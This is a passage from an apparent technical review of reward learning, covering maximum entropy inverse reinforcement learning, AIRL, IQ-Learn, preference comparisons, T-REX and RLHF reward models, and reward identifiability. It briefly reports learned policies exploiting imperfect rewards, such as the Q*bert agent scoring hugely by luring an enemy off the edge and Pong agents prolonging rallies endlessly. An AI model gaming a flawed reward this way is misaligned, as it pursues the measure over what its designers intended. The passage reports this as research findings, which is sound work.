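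They tested the causal entropy method on a simulated helicopter, using five deliberately noisy demonstrations of hovering, each 100 steps long. A maximum margin method produced a poor controller because no optimal flight under any cost function had the same features as the noisy demonstrations. The controller that was optimal for the causal entropy cost did at least as well as the demonstrations on the true cost, and often better. The theory guarantees that it will do at least as well when the costs are quadratic and the features are right, so the simulation mainly shows how badly the maximum margin method handled imperfect demonstrations.

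### Turning a policy back into a reward

The soft-optimal policy for a given reward is the softmax of a Q-function that satisfies the soft Bellman equations:

$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')],\qquad V(s)=\beta\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)/\beta}.$$

In the ordinary Bellman equations, $V(s)$ is the largest of the Q-values, and the soft version approaches that maximum as β shrinks. If $\gamma$ is below 1, we can start from any guess at $Q$ and apply the two equations repeatedly, and each round multiplies the error by at most $\gamma$. Each reward therefore has exactly one soft Q-function.

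The equations also run backwards:

$$r(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')].$$

This formula is the inverse soft Bellman operator. For any table of numbers $Q$, it gives the one reward for which $Q$ is the correct soft Q-function, without search or optimisation. The later sections on comparisons and language models rely heavily on this step.

An observer of behaviour has only $\pi$, however, and the earlier identity $\beta\log\pi(a\mid s)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$ gives $Q-V$ but not $V$. Substituting it into the operator shows what is missing:

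$$r(s,a)=\beta\log\pi(a\mid s)+V(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')].$$

Any choice of $V$ gives a reward that explains the policy perfectly. In the two-step example with $\beta=1$, the log-probabilities of L and R are −0.313 and −1.313, and that of "finish" is 0 because it is the only option. Four choices of $V$ give the following rewards.

| $V(s_0)$, $V(s_1)$, $V(s_2)$ | Reward for L | Reward for R | Finishing in $s_1$ | Finishing in $s_2$ |
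|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.313, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 6.313, 6, 5 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| 1.313, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 0 | −0.313 | −1.313 | 0 | 0 |

The rows differ by potential shaping. The last row is just the log-probability of each action. Rawat and Rust call it the trivial estimator because it fits any behaviour but gives the observer no new information. All the rows produce the same behaviour in the original environment. But if L is rewired to lead to $s_2$ and R to $s_1$, an agent with either of the first two rewards switches and takes R 73.1% of the time, while an agent with either of the last two still prefers L. Much of the later research aimed to recover rewards like those in the first two rows.

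### The same model in economics

Economists had reached these equations about twenty years earlier by modelling passing tastes that an observer cannot see. In the dynamic discrete choice models that Rust introduced in 1987, a person in state $s$ gets $r(s,a)+\varepsilon(a)$ from action $a$, where $\varepsilon(a)$ is the person's passing taste for that action. If the tastes are independent Gumbel draws with scale β and mean zero, the expected value of the best option equals the soft value $V(s)$.

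So the entropy bonus, which one field treats as a reward for randomness, is in the other field the average benefit of acting on tastes that the observer missed. A person takes a normally unattractive action only when an unusually strong taste favours it. Given that the person chose an action, their average taste for it is $-\beta\log\pi(a\mid s)$, and averaging this over actions gives β times the entropy of the policy.

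Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the two models give the same Q-function, policy and distribution of recorded trajectories if they share the same reward, discount factor and transition probabilities, the Gumbel tastes are independent across actions and dates, and the scale of the tastes equals the entropy weight. Tastes with a non-zero mean shift every Q-value by a constant but do not change behaviour. Under these conditions, recorded behaviour cannot distinguish the two models. Rawat and Rust, slightly more cautiously, call the models "nearly isomorphic". Their caution is reasonable because the conditions are strong, and they fail if someone's unseen taste for a route lasts for weeks or if tastes follow a normal distribution.

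The two fields also developed similar algorithms. Rust's nested fixed point method searches over reward parameters in an outer loop and, for each candidate, solves the soft Bellman equations in an inner loop. Maximum entropy methods do much the same. The inner loop takes a lot of computation when there are many states.

In 1993 Hotz and Miller found a way to avoid solving it repeatedly. Their starting point was that choice probabilities already reveal differences in value:

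$$\beta\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi(a'\mid s)}=Q(s,a)-Q(s,a').$$

The economist first estimates $\pi$ directly, for instance by counting how often people take each action in each state. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the economist can use the estimated policy to compute the expected total of each feature after each action, and the expected contribution of the unseen tastes, by solving linear equations once. A standard logit regression then estimates the weights. Errors in the first-stage estimate of $\pi$ carry over into the weights, and those errors can be large for rarely visited states.

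Economists also had to choose $V$, and often did so by assuming that they knew the reward of one action in every state, called an anchor. If the transition probabilities and discount factor are also known, the anchor determines the whole reward. Rawat and Rust warn that this assumption is far from harmless. An economist who anchored the two-step example by setting the rewards for R and for finishing to zero would obtain the third row of the table, which fits perfectly but gives the wrong prediction for the rewired version.

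### Adversarial methods

Neither approach scaled easily to a robot with dozens of joints, where nobody can list the states or write down the transition probabilities. In 2016 guided cost learning replaced the hand-made features with a neural network and the exact calculation with estimates from sampled trajectories. It also ran only a few steps of reinforcement learning per reward update instead of fully solving the reinforcement learning problem each time.

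Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced in the same year, trains a policy network against a discriminator network, which estimates the probability $D(s,a)$ that a state $s$ and action $a$ came from the expert. The policy receives a higher reward where $D(s,a)$ is higher. The method needs only samples of behaviour, and if training reaches its ideal end point, the policy visits each state and takes each action there exactly as often as the expert does.

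At that point the discriminator has nothing left to detect and outputs 0.5 everywhere, so it is useless as a reward. GAIL yields a policy and no account of what the policy is for. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, changed the discriminator so that a reward would survive. Their method, AIRL, uses

$$D(s,a)=\frac{e^{f(s,a)}}{e^{f(s,a)}+\pi(a\mid s)},$$

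where $f$ is a neural network and $\pi$ is the learner's current policy, whose probabilities the computer already knows. The policy's reward is $\log D-\log(1-D)$, which simplifies to $f(s,a)-\log\pi(a\mid s)$. Maximising its average means maximising $f$ plus an entropy bonus, with $\beta=1$.

If $f$ can be any function of state and action, training ends with $f=\log\pi$, which is the soft advantage. Once the learner behaves like the expert, the best discriminator again outputs 0.5, and that requires $e^{f}=\pi$. In the two-step example, AIRL in this form returns −0.313 for L and −1.313 for R, as shown in the last row of the table. Fu and colleagues call such a reward "entangled" with the dynamics because it scores each action by what the expert would do in the training environment, and it often just encourages mimicry after the dynamics change.

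Their remedy was to build the shaping into the network:

$$f(s,a,s')=g(s)+\gamma h(s')-h(s).$$

Here $g$ is meant to become the reward and $h$ to account for everything else. Since $g$ depends only on the state, it cannot score actions directly. In the two-step example, training must still make $f$ one unit higher for L than for R. Both actions start in $s_0$, so $g(s_0)$ cannot create the difference, and $h(s_1)$ must exceed $h(s_2)$ by 1. Finishing must still have an advantage of zero in both states, so $g(s_1)$ must also exceed $g(s_2)$ by 1. The learner can therefore no longer arrive at the last two rows of the table. It gets payoffs such as 1 and 0, or 6 and 5, which remain useful after the rewiring.

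The general theorem requires deterministic transitions, a true reward that depends only on the state, and an environment connected in a way that lets functions of the current state be distinguished from functions of the next state. Under these conditions, $g$ equals the true reward and $h$ equals the true value function, each up to a constant. Fu's team also proved a converse: a reward that gives the right policy under every possible dynamics must depend only on the state.

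The second condition is the main concern. If the demonstrator in the example liked taking L for its own sake, AIRL would still assign the reward to $s_1$ and wrongly predict a switch after the rewiring. AIRL cannot detect this error from the demonstrations, because both explanations fit them equally well.

In experiments, AIRL matched GAIL at imitation and did far better when the environment changed. In small random problems with 16 states and a known reward, it recovered that reward up to a constant. The best-known test involved a simulated four-legged "ant" that lost the use of two legs. Rawat and Rust report that the GAIL-trained ant failed completely, while a learner trained on AIRL's reward in the damaged body developed a new crawling gait. AIRL had the advantage of this second round of training, but the ability to retrain is the practical reason to recover a reward. A version without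 protection against shaping failed in such transfer tests, so the form of $f$ mattered. However, Fu's team used demonstrations from policies they had trained on a known reward, in environments that satisfied their connectivity condition, and these conditions may not hold when the demonstrations come from human experts.

Rawat and Rust argue that people's rewards usually depend on their actions, since reading a chapter or buying a car has its own cost. They describe a 2026 study of serialised-fiction readers in which Lee and colleagues dropped the restriction that rewards depend only on the state. Lee and colleagues instead used an assumption from economics, that a reader who quits gets a reward of zero from then on. With that value fixed, they recovered the rest of the reward function and used it to predict how readers would respond to different paywalls.

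### IQ-Learn

Adversarial training is often unstable, because the reward and the policy keep changing in response to each other. Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, removed the contest by learning a single function. They began with the standard objective, which looks for a reward that scores the expert highly and every other policy poorly:

$$\max_r\min_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{E}[r(s,a)]-\mathbb{E}_\pi[r(s,a)]-H(\pi)-\psi(r),$$

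where $\mathbb{E}_E$ averages over the expert's steps and $\psi$ penalises extreme rewards. The inverse soft Bellman operator lets $Q$ replace $r$ as the unknown. And once $Q$ is given, nobody has to search for the best policy, because it is the softmax of $Q$. What remains is one maximisation, again with $\beta=1$:

$$\max_Q\;\mathbb{E}_{E}\Big[\phi\big(Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]\big)\Big]-(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}[V(s_0)],\qquad V(s)=\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}.$$

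The expression inside $\phi$ is the reward that $Q$ implies, and the first term raises it on the steps the expert took. The second term lowers the value of the starting states, which stops the learner from raising every Q-value at once. The function $\phi$ penalises large rewards. With $\phi(x)=x-\alpha x^2$, for example, the squared term outweighs the linear term when the reward is large. The objective is concave in $Q$, so it has a single best solution when the Q-values are stored in a table, but this is not guaranteed when $Q$ is a neural network.

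Garg's team needed to add fewer than 15 lines of code to a standard soft Q-learning program. For tasks with continuous actions, the sum in $V$ becomes an integral that is hard to compute, so they train a separate policy network. IQ-Learn can also learn from a fixed set of recordings without access to the environment, and in that setting it beat earlier methods when given a single expert demonstration. On Atari games, Garg's team report scores three to seven times those of earlier methods, with a third of the environment steps. The implied rewards correlated strongly with the real rewards in the games and simulators.

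That correlation is encouraging, but the recovered reward depends heavily on the penalty. Without it, so that $\phi(x)=x$, the values along the expert's trajectories cancel and the objective is the average of $\log\pi(a\mid s)$ over the expert's actions. Maximising that average is behavioural cloning, which copies the policy directly and leaves $V$ undetermined. A very small squared penalty determines $V$ by making the rewards on the expert's steps as close to zero as possible. In the two-step example, this gives a reward of 0.134 both for taking L and for finishing in $s_1$, and −0.366 both for taking R and for finishing in $s_2$. Half of the difference between the two routes comes from the action and half from the state. After the rewiring, the routes have the same total reward, so an agent trained on it would choose between them at random. A recovered reward can therefore track the true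 one closely in the training environment and still transfer badly.

Rawat and Rust cite a 2025 result that GAIL and IQ-Learn constrain the Q-function only on the states and actions that the expert's behaviour covers, so elsewhere the implied reward depends on how the network extrapolates.

### How many demonstrations are enough

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the error of these methods shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ for $n$ demonstrations when the reward is a weighted sum of known features. For years the theory had suggested a rate of $1/\sqrt n$. With the new rate, a hundred times as many demonstrations cut the bound on the error by a factor of 100 rather than 10. The error is the amount by which the KL divergence between the expert's trajectories and the learner's exceeds the divergence under the best available weights.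 The result covers continuous states and actions, holds even if no choice of weights reproduces the expert exactly, and doesn't require the expert to visit every state.

The proof rests on a close link between two procedures. One chooses the reward under which the expert falls least short of the soft-optimal policy, as causal entropy methods and GAIL do. The other chooses the reward whose soft-optimal policy makes the recorded actions most likely. The two agree if data are unlimited or outcomes are deterministic, but with limited data and random outcomes, luck makes them differ. If a coin flip happens to favour the expert in seven recordings out of ten, the first procedure credits the expert with the extra payoff, while the second uses only the expert's choices. The first is nevertheless easier to compute, because it remains a convex problem when outcomes are random and the second generally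 does not.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also consider rewards of the form $\beta\log\pi(a\mid s)$ (the last row of the table). The two procedures agree on any data set for these rewards, so fitting a policy by ordinary maximum likelihood is already a form of inverse reinforcement learning, although the reward it recovers is the trivial one.

The squared error in the reward weights falls at the same $1/n$ rate, but only in a norm that measures each direction by its effect on behaviour. A change in the weights that does not alter the policy has zero size in this norm, and more demonstrations of the same task will not reveal it. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that some of these hidden differences matter, because they would change the best action in states that the demonstrator never reached. Asking people to compare pieces of behaviour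 can settle such cases, but it requires more mental effort from them.

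## Fitting a reward to pairwise comparisons, 2011–2023

Methods that learn from demonstrations assume the demonstrator is roughly competent. Suppose L is hard to carry out in the two-step example, so a person who wants to finish in $s_1$ takes R by mistake in 73.1% of runs. Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning would infer that finishing in $s_2$ is worth 1 more than finishing in $s_1$. But if the same person watched recordings of both runs, they would prefer the L run, so a learner that uses comparisons can do better than its demonstrator.

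In 2011 Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis restated inverse reinforcement learning as a problem of eliciting preferences, so that one Bayesian framework covered both. Christiano and colleagues describe two other predecessors of their own work. Akrour's team (2012, 2014) asked for comparisons of whole trajectories and assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of hand-coded features. They worked on small discrete problems and continuous ones with only four degrees of freedom. Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012) assumed that the reward was the distance to an unknown target policy, and tested their method on simulated answers drawn from their own model.

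### Learning from clips of one or two seconds

In 2017 Christiano's team replaced the hand-coded features with neural networks. Their method runs three processes at the same time:

1. The policy acts in the environment, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm updates it to collect more predicted reward.
2. The program picks pairs of segments from the resulting trajectories and shows them to a person as clips one to two seconds long. The person chooses one, declares a tie or answers "can't tell".
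3. Supervised learning fits a reward network $\hat r$ to the answers.

The third process uses the Bradley–Terry model, with the summed predicted reward as each clip's score:

$$\hat P(A\succ B)=\sigma\Big(\sum_{t\in A}\hat r_t-\sum_{t\in B}\hat r_t\Big),\qquad \text{loss}=-\sum_{(A,B)}\Big[\mu_A\log\hat P(A\succ B)+\mu_B\log\hat P(B\succ A)\Big].$$

If the person chose A, $\mu_A$ is 1 and $\mu_B$ is 0. For a tie both are 0.5, and the program discards pairs that the person could not compare. The loss is cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. Suppose the network scores A one unit above B, so that it predicts A with probability 0.731. The loss is 0.313 if the person chooses A and 1.313 if the person chooses B. Training raises the chosen clip's total and lowers the other's, by an amount proportional to the probability the network gave to the clip that was not chosen (0.269 in the first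 case and 0.731 in the second). A single answer does not show which moment in the clip led to the preference, so the network can learn this only from many clips that have some moments in common.

People sometimes press the wrong key even when the choice is obvious, so the team assumed a 10% chance that an answer is random. This caps the predicted probability at 0.95, so a single mistake adds at most 3.0 to the loss. They also trained three reward networks, each on a separate random resample of the answers, and used the average of their normalised outputs as the policy's reward.

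With 700 human comparisons per task, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks without access to the true reward. With 5,500 comparisons per game, the policy improved substantially on most of the seven Atari games tested, but on Q\*bert it never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. On the driving game Enduro, it beat the same algorithm trained on the true score, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking a car and the score counts only completed overtakings. Each comparison took a person three to five seconds, so each task needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time.

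These experiments test whether comparisons can convey a reward that the experimenters already know. The contractors' instructions were close to the true reward (for one robot, that it should move to the right as fast as possible). Each result with human feedback comes from a single run. The experimenters also trained behaviours that had no existing reward function, giving the feedback themselves. A one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour.

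The robots did slightly better with a reward learned from 1,400 simulated comparisons than with the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward gave credit to behaviour that usually comes before a high reward, which makes learning easier. If so, the network had learned something closer to a shaped version of the true reward than to a copy of it.

Asking for comparisons throughout training was essential. When the team collected all of them at the start, the reward network captured only part of the true reward, because the improving policy reached situations that the early clips did not cover. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so it kept the same rally going endlessly. Single frames were much less informative per comparison than clips, although longer clips gave less information per frame.

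### Choosing which pairs to ask about

Because human time is scarce, *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) treats the choice of queries as a key part of these methods. A comparison is useful when plausible reward functions predict different answers. Uncertainty about the answer is not enough, since a person shown two identical clips would choose at random and the learner would gain nothing from the choice.

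Christiano's team measured this disagreement with their three networks. They drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed and asked about the pairs whose predicted probabilities varied most across the networks. In the two-step example, suppose one network assigns finishing in $s_1$ a value 1 higher than finishing in $s_2$, and another assigns it a value 1 lower. Their predicted probabilities that the person will choose the L run are 0.731 and 0.269, which differ enough to make the pair worth asking about. For two identical runs, both networks predict 0.5, so the variance is zero. The team called this rule a crude approximation, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random.

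Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues chose comparisons more deliberately in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2017). They assumed the reward was a weighted sum of known features and kept a probability distribution over the weights. Their program constructed each pair of trajectories so that either answer would eliminate as much of that distribution as possible. If every answer were noiseless and halved the candidates, ten questions would identify one reward among 1,024.

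Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, went further by asking for comparisons of trajectories that nobody had produced. A language model first writes a small set of features, such as hospital capacity and the severity of restrictions in a pandemic. The program then invents feature totals, picks the most informative pair and has a judge choose the better one. Each pair differs in at most two features, to make the choice easier. With simulated answers from a known reward, the method needed no more comparisons than one that used real trajectories. It was also more accurate than having a language model write the reward function directly. Some of the imagined trajectories are physically impossible, but this matters little as long as the judge can still say which would be better.

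### Ranking demonstrations to go beyond them

Comparisons can also come from existing demonstrations. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) introduced T-REX in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*. The method starts with a handful of demonstrations ranked from worst to best. It cuts them into thousands of pairs of snippets, labels the snippet from the higher-ranked demonstration as preferred, and fits a reward network with the Bradley–Terry loss. It then trains a policy on that reward without further human input.

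The ranking shows which features increase as performance improves. If players pass more cars in the better runs of a driving game, the network learns to reward passing cars, and the policy can pass more of them than any demonstrator did. A ranking also rules out the zero reward, which gives every trajectory the same return.

For the Atari tests, the team took 12 demonstrations per game from partly trained agents and ranked them by their true scores. The table gives the best average score over three training runs, with 30 games per run.

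| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 356 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 0.3 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 0.3 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 0 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −21 |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 0 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 370 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games and more than doubled its score in four. On Q\*bert, however, the learned reward matched the true one poorly, and the policy got its huge score by repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge. On Pong, T-REX came to favour long games with no clear winner, much as Christiano's policy did when it learned only from comparisons collected at the start. The choice of snippets may also have helped T-REX extrapolate, because in most games the preferred snippet never began earlier in its run than the other one, which favours rewards that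 grow as a game progresses.

T-REX doesn't need perfect rankings. On a simulated hopping robot, it tolerated errors in about 15% of pairs. When online workers judged the Atari demonstrations, their labels matched the true ranking for only 63–88% of pairs, depending on the game, but the resulting policies beat the demonstrator in five of the eight games.

T-REX scored nothing on Hero, a game in which random exploration seldom finds any reward. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) dealt with such games by first imitating expert demonstrations and then improving the policy with comparisons. Brown's team object that this method often performs much worse than the demonstrator despite thousands of queries, because part of its loss favours the demonstrator's actions.

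Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, removed the need for a person to rank demonstrations. Their method, D-REX, copies the demonstrator's policy by behavioural cloning and runs the copy with increasing amounts of random noise. It ranks the runs by noise level, assuming that noisier runs are worse, and then applies T-REX to the ranking. On simulated robots and Atari games, the resulting policies could significantly outperform the demonstrator.

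The method depends on the demonstrator being better than random. For the clumsy demonstrator who takes R in 73.1% of runs, noise raises L toward 50%, so D-REX would rank the improved runs as worse. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) questions whether performance falls steadily with noise in more complex domains. It adds that T-REX and D-REX both train a policy on a fixed reward, which may be wrong in states the demonstrations never reached.

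The D-REX paper also gives a condition that guarantees an improvement on the demonstrations. For a reward that is a weighted sum of features, with weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1, the condition is

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\mathcal D)>\epsilon_\Phi+\frac{2\|\epsilon\|_\infty}{1-\gamma}.$$

The left side is the gap between the optimal return and the demonstrations' average return, so the condition is easier to meet when the demonstrator is worse. On the right, $\|\epsilon\|_\infty$ is the largest error in the learned reward, and $\epsilon_\Phi$ is the largest difference between the feature expectations of the optimal policy and the learned one. With $\gamma=0.99$ and reward errors of up to 0.01 per state, the second term is 2. For comparison, a reward of 1 at every step gives a return of 100.

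Another of its results is weaker than it sounds, because quite different rewards could remain even after comparisons rule out most of the space of possible weights. If each comparison were a random cut through that space, about seven would remove 99% of its volume. With ten features, however, a ball with 1% of the original volume still has 63% of the original width.

### Scoring whole responses

Choosing the better of two summaries takes less time and skill than writing a good one, so comparisons suited language models too. Ziegler and colleagues (2019) applied the method to text, and Stiennon and colleagues (2020) used it to train models to write summaries. Liu and colleagues explain that the reward model is usually a pretrained language model with its final layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. This number scores the whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$, rather than each step.

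In its simplest form, the score is $r(x,y)=\theta\cdot\varphi(x,y)$, where $\varphi$ is the model's internal representation of the prompt and response (4,096 numbers in the language model LLaMA 7B). If $\varphi$ is fixed, fitting the reward is ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' features. Liu and colleagues reproduce a comparison in which a user asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". The user preferred the other model's answer, which named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking recent sources. This label alone does not show whether the user valued the name, the detail or the caution.

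Reward-then-RL for language models usually has three stages. Developers fine-tune a model on written demonstrations, fit a reward model to comparisons, and then train the policy on that reward with a KL penalty for diverging from the fine-tuned model. Unlike in Christiano's robot experiments, they often collect the comparisons before training the policy. That approach failed on Pong, but the KL penalty reduces the risk of a similar failure.

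To train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI asked people to rank several responses at once. It then split each ranking of $K$ responses into $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so a ranking of nine gives 36. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) proved that fitting a reward to these pairs works but wastes some information. With enough data, it is more accurate to fit the whole ranking as a series of choices, first of the best response, then of the best of the rest, and so on.

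### When the fitted reward misleads

Zhu's team also worked out how accurately maximum likelihood recovers a reward that really is a weighted sum of known features. Let $x_i$ be the difference between the features of the two responses in comparison $i$. With $n$ comparisons and $d$ features, the estimate $\hat\theta$ satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|_\Sigma\le C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}},\qquad \|v\|_\Sigma^2=\frac1n\sum_i(v\cdot x_i)^2.$$

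The constant $C$ grows exponentially with the largest possible reward, because when one option is far better than another, people's choices give little information about how much better it is. The norm on the left counts an error only to the extent that it affects the pairs people compared. The bound therefore guarantees convergence of $\hat\theta$ itself only if the comparisons cover every direction in which the weights can vary. When each option has its own reward, a chain of comparisons must link every option to every other. Zhu and colleagues set the overall level of the rewards by requiring the weights to sum to zero.

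A policy that picks the option with the highest estimated reward can fail even when this error is small. Zhu and colleagues give an example with four options, where the true weights on the two features that matter are −1 and 0.1. Of the $n$ comparisons, $n-1$ are between options 1 and 2, and one is between options 2 and 3.

| Option | Features | True reward | Estimate after one unlucky answer |
|---|---|---|---|
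| 1 | (1, 1) | −0.9 | about 1.5 |
| 2 | (1, 0) | −1.0 | about 1.4 |
| 3 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 1) | 0.1 | about 0.1 |

With probability 0.269, the person who compares options 2 and 3 chooses option 2, although it is worse. Nothing else in the data gives information about the first feature, so maximum likelihood makes its weight as large as a cap on the weights allows (the last column uses their cap, a length of 2, and a large $n$). The policy then picks option 1, which is 1.0 worse than option 4. More comparisons of options 1 and 2 do not help, so the average loss stays above 0.1 however large $n$ becomes.

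Pessimism repairs this by choosing the option with the best worst case. Instead of the estimated reward, the policy maximises

$$\hat\theta\cdot\varphi-f\sqrt{\varphi^\top\Sigma^{-1}\varphi},\qquad \Sigma=\frac1n\sum_i x_ix_i^\top,$$

where $f$ is the width of the confidence bound and shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. Only one comparison in $n$ involves the first feature, so the square root for options 1 and 2 grows like $\sqrt n$ and cancels the shrinking of $f$. Their penalty never goes away. The penalty for option 4 shrinks towards zero, so option 4 eventually wins. In general, the pessimistic policy's loss falls like $1/\sqrt n$ if the data cover the features of the best policy. If they cover only a mediocre policy, the guarantee is only that the learner will do about as well as that one.

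A learner that can still ask questions can use the same calculation to choose the next one, and so resolve the uncertainty instead of avoiding it. Zhu and colleagues suggest asking about the pair whose feature difference the data cover worst, which here means a pair that differs in the first feature.

Nobody can compute this penalty exactly for neural networks, and Zhu's bound for non-linear rewards does not shrink to zero as data accumulate. Zhu and colleagues see the KL penalty in reward-then-RL as a practical substitute, because it keeps the policy within the range of the data. But the KL penalty applies to every departure from the reference policy, even towards responses whose quality the comparisons have already settled.

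They also connect comparisons with maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning. A demonstration is a choice from a larger set of options, so both methods maximise the same kind of likelihood when outcomes are deterministic, and the same proof gives an error bound for demonstrations. But that bound includes the number of possible trajectories, which exceeds a million after 20 choices between two actions. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, add that the comparison likelihood has a unique solution if the reward of one reference action is known, which is the anchor economists use.

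### Other losses and the strength of a preference

Zeng and colleagues derive the Bradley–Terry loss by assuming that judges perceive each option's reward with independent Gumbel noise, as in Rust's model of passing tastes. Real judges may err differently. Some researchers keep the formula but replace its summed reward with a measure of regret, while others change the loss itself.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues consider judges who make no mistakes. They think this assumption may suit labels from a language model better than the Bradley–Terry model does. Each answer becomes a constraint on the reward weights $w$. If the judge prefers trajectory A to trajectory B, and their feature totals are $\Phi_A$ and $\Phi_B$, the weights must satisfy $w\cdot(\Phi_A-\Phi_B)\ge\epsilon$ for a small positive $\epsilon$. A linear program finds weights that satisfy all the constraints. The most useful next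 question is the one on which the remaining candidate weights disagree by the widest margin.

Like strict optimality, this approach loses information about the size of rewards. One contradictory answer can also leave the linear program with no solution.

In practice the Bradley–Terry model often loses this information too, because most data sets contain each pair only once and nobody sees how often a judge would choose each option. Kaufmann, Metz and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, look for the missing strength in other signals, such as how quickly a person answered or how many raters agreed. Their method groups comparisons within which the signal should be reliable (all those from one rater, for instance) and ranks them from strongest to weakest preference. If $s_1$ and $s_2$ now stand for the predicted differences in reward between winner and loser in a stronger and a weaker comparison,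 the probability of the ranking is

$$\frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1}+e^{s_2}+1}\cdot\frac{e^{s_2}}{e^{s_2}+1}.$$

The 1 in each denominator represents an imaginary comparison with no difference in reward, which must come last. With only one comparison in the group, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry. With two comparisons, reward differences of 2 and then 1 give a probability of 0.49, and the reverse order gives 0.22. The Bradley–Terry loss is the same for both orders.

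On simulated data with informative response times, the method needed 61–83% as many comparisons to match Bradley–Terry. On real language data, using agreement among four raters raised the reward model's accuracy on RewardBench 2, a separate test set, by 3 percentage points, and matched the Bradley–Terry result with about 30% fewer pairs. Raters' own statements that a preference was slight or clear added only 0.6 points, which could be chance, and response times were not useful. Kaufmann and colleagues suspect that the times were misleading because raters also had to answer other questions about each pair. Using agreement is expensive because several people must judge every pair, and raters may split because they want different things rather than because each has a weak preference.

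## What demonstrations and comparisons can determine about a reward, 2021–2026

More data make an estimated reward more precise, but no number of demonstrations can distinguish payoffs of 1 and 0 from payoffs of 6 and 5 in the two-step example. A reward is partially identifiable when several reward functions fit unlimited data equally well, as they do here. In the early 2020s, researchers worked out which reward functions cannot be distinguished with each of the most common kinds of data.

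### Potential shaping

Much of the ambiguity comes from potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. Take any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, with Φ equal to 0 once a run has ended. The shaped reward is

$$r'(s,a,s')=r(s,a,s')+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

Along a trajectory, the bonus for entering each state cancels the charge for leaving it. A segment of $n$ steps from $s_0$ to $s_n$ therefore has the return

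$$G'=G+\gamma^n\Phi(s_n)-\Phi(s_0),$$

and for a complete run only $-\Phi(s_0)$ is left over. Since an agent can't change where it starts, shaping doesn't favour any policy over another. The values $V(s)$ and $Q(s,a)$ both fall by $\Phi(s)$, so the advantages stay the same. This is useful to a programmer, who can reward progress towards a goal without changing which policy is best. For an observer who is trying to infer the reward, it means that many different rewards look alike.

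In the two-step example, let $\Phi(s_1)=1$ and let Φ be 0 everywhere else. The reward for taking L is now 1, because L enters $s_1$, and the reward for finishing in $s_1$ is $1-1=0$. This moves the reward from the last step to the first. With β = 1, the data change as follows.

| Observation | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| A soft-optimal agent takes L | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| A judge prefers the full L run to the full R run | 0.731 | 0.731 |
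| A judge prefers the step "finish in $s_1$" to "finish in $s_2$" | 0.731 | 0.5 |

Only the comparison of single steps reveals where the payment is.

### What each kind of data leaves open

Skalse and colleagues treat a data source as a function that takes a reward and returns data, such as a policy or a set of preference probabilities. Rewards that produce the same data form a class, and no algorithm can identify the correct one within a class without further assumptions. A data source is sufficient for a given use of the reward if all the rewards in a class lead to the same result. For example, comparisons of full runs can't show whether the reward in the two-step example is for L or for finishing in $s_1$. This ambiguity doesn't matter for finding the best policy in this environment, but it does matter for predicting what the person would do in another one.

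Their main results, for unlimited data from a known environment, are in this table.

| Data | Changes to the reward that leave the data the same | A reward that fits as well as payoffs of 1 and 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal policy | Any change that keeps the same best actions | Payoffs of 1,000 and 0 |
| Soft-optimal or Boltzmann-rational policy | Potential shaping; moving reward between an action's possible next states while keeping its average | Payoffs of 6 and 5 |
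| Noisy comparisons of full trajectories | Potential shaping with the same Φ in all starting states; any change to unreachable steps | A payment of 1 for taking L |
| Noisy comparisons of segments of any length | Changes to impossible steps only | None |
| Noiseless comparisons of full trajectories | The same as for noisy ones, plus rescaling and sometimes more | Payoffs of 1,000 and 0 |
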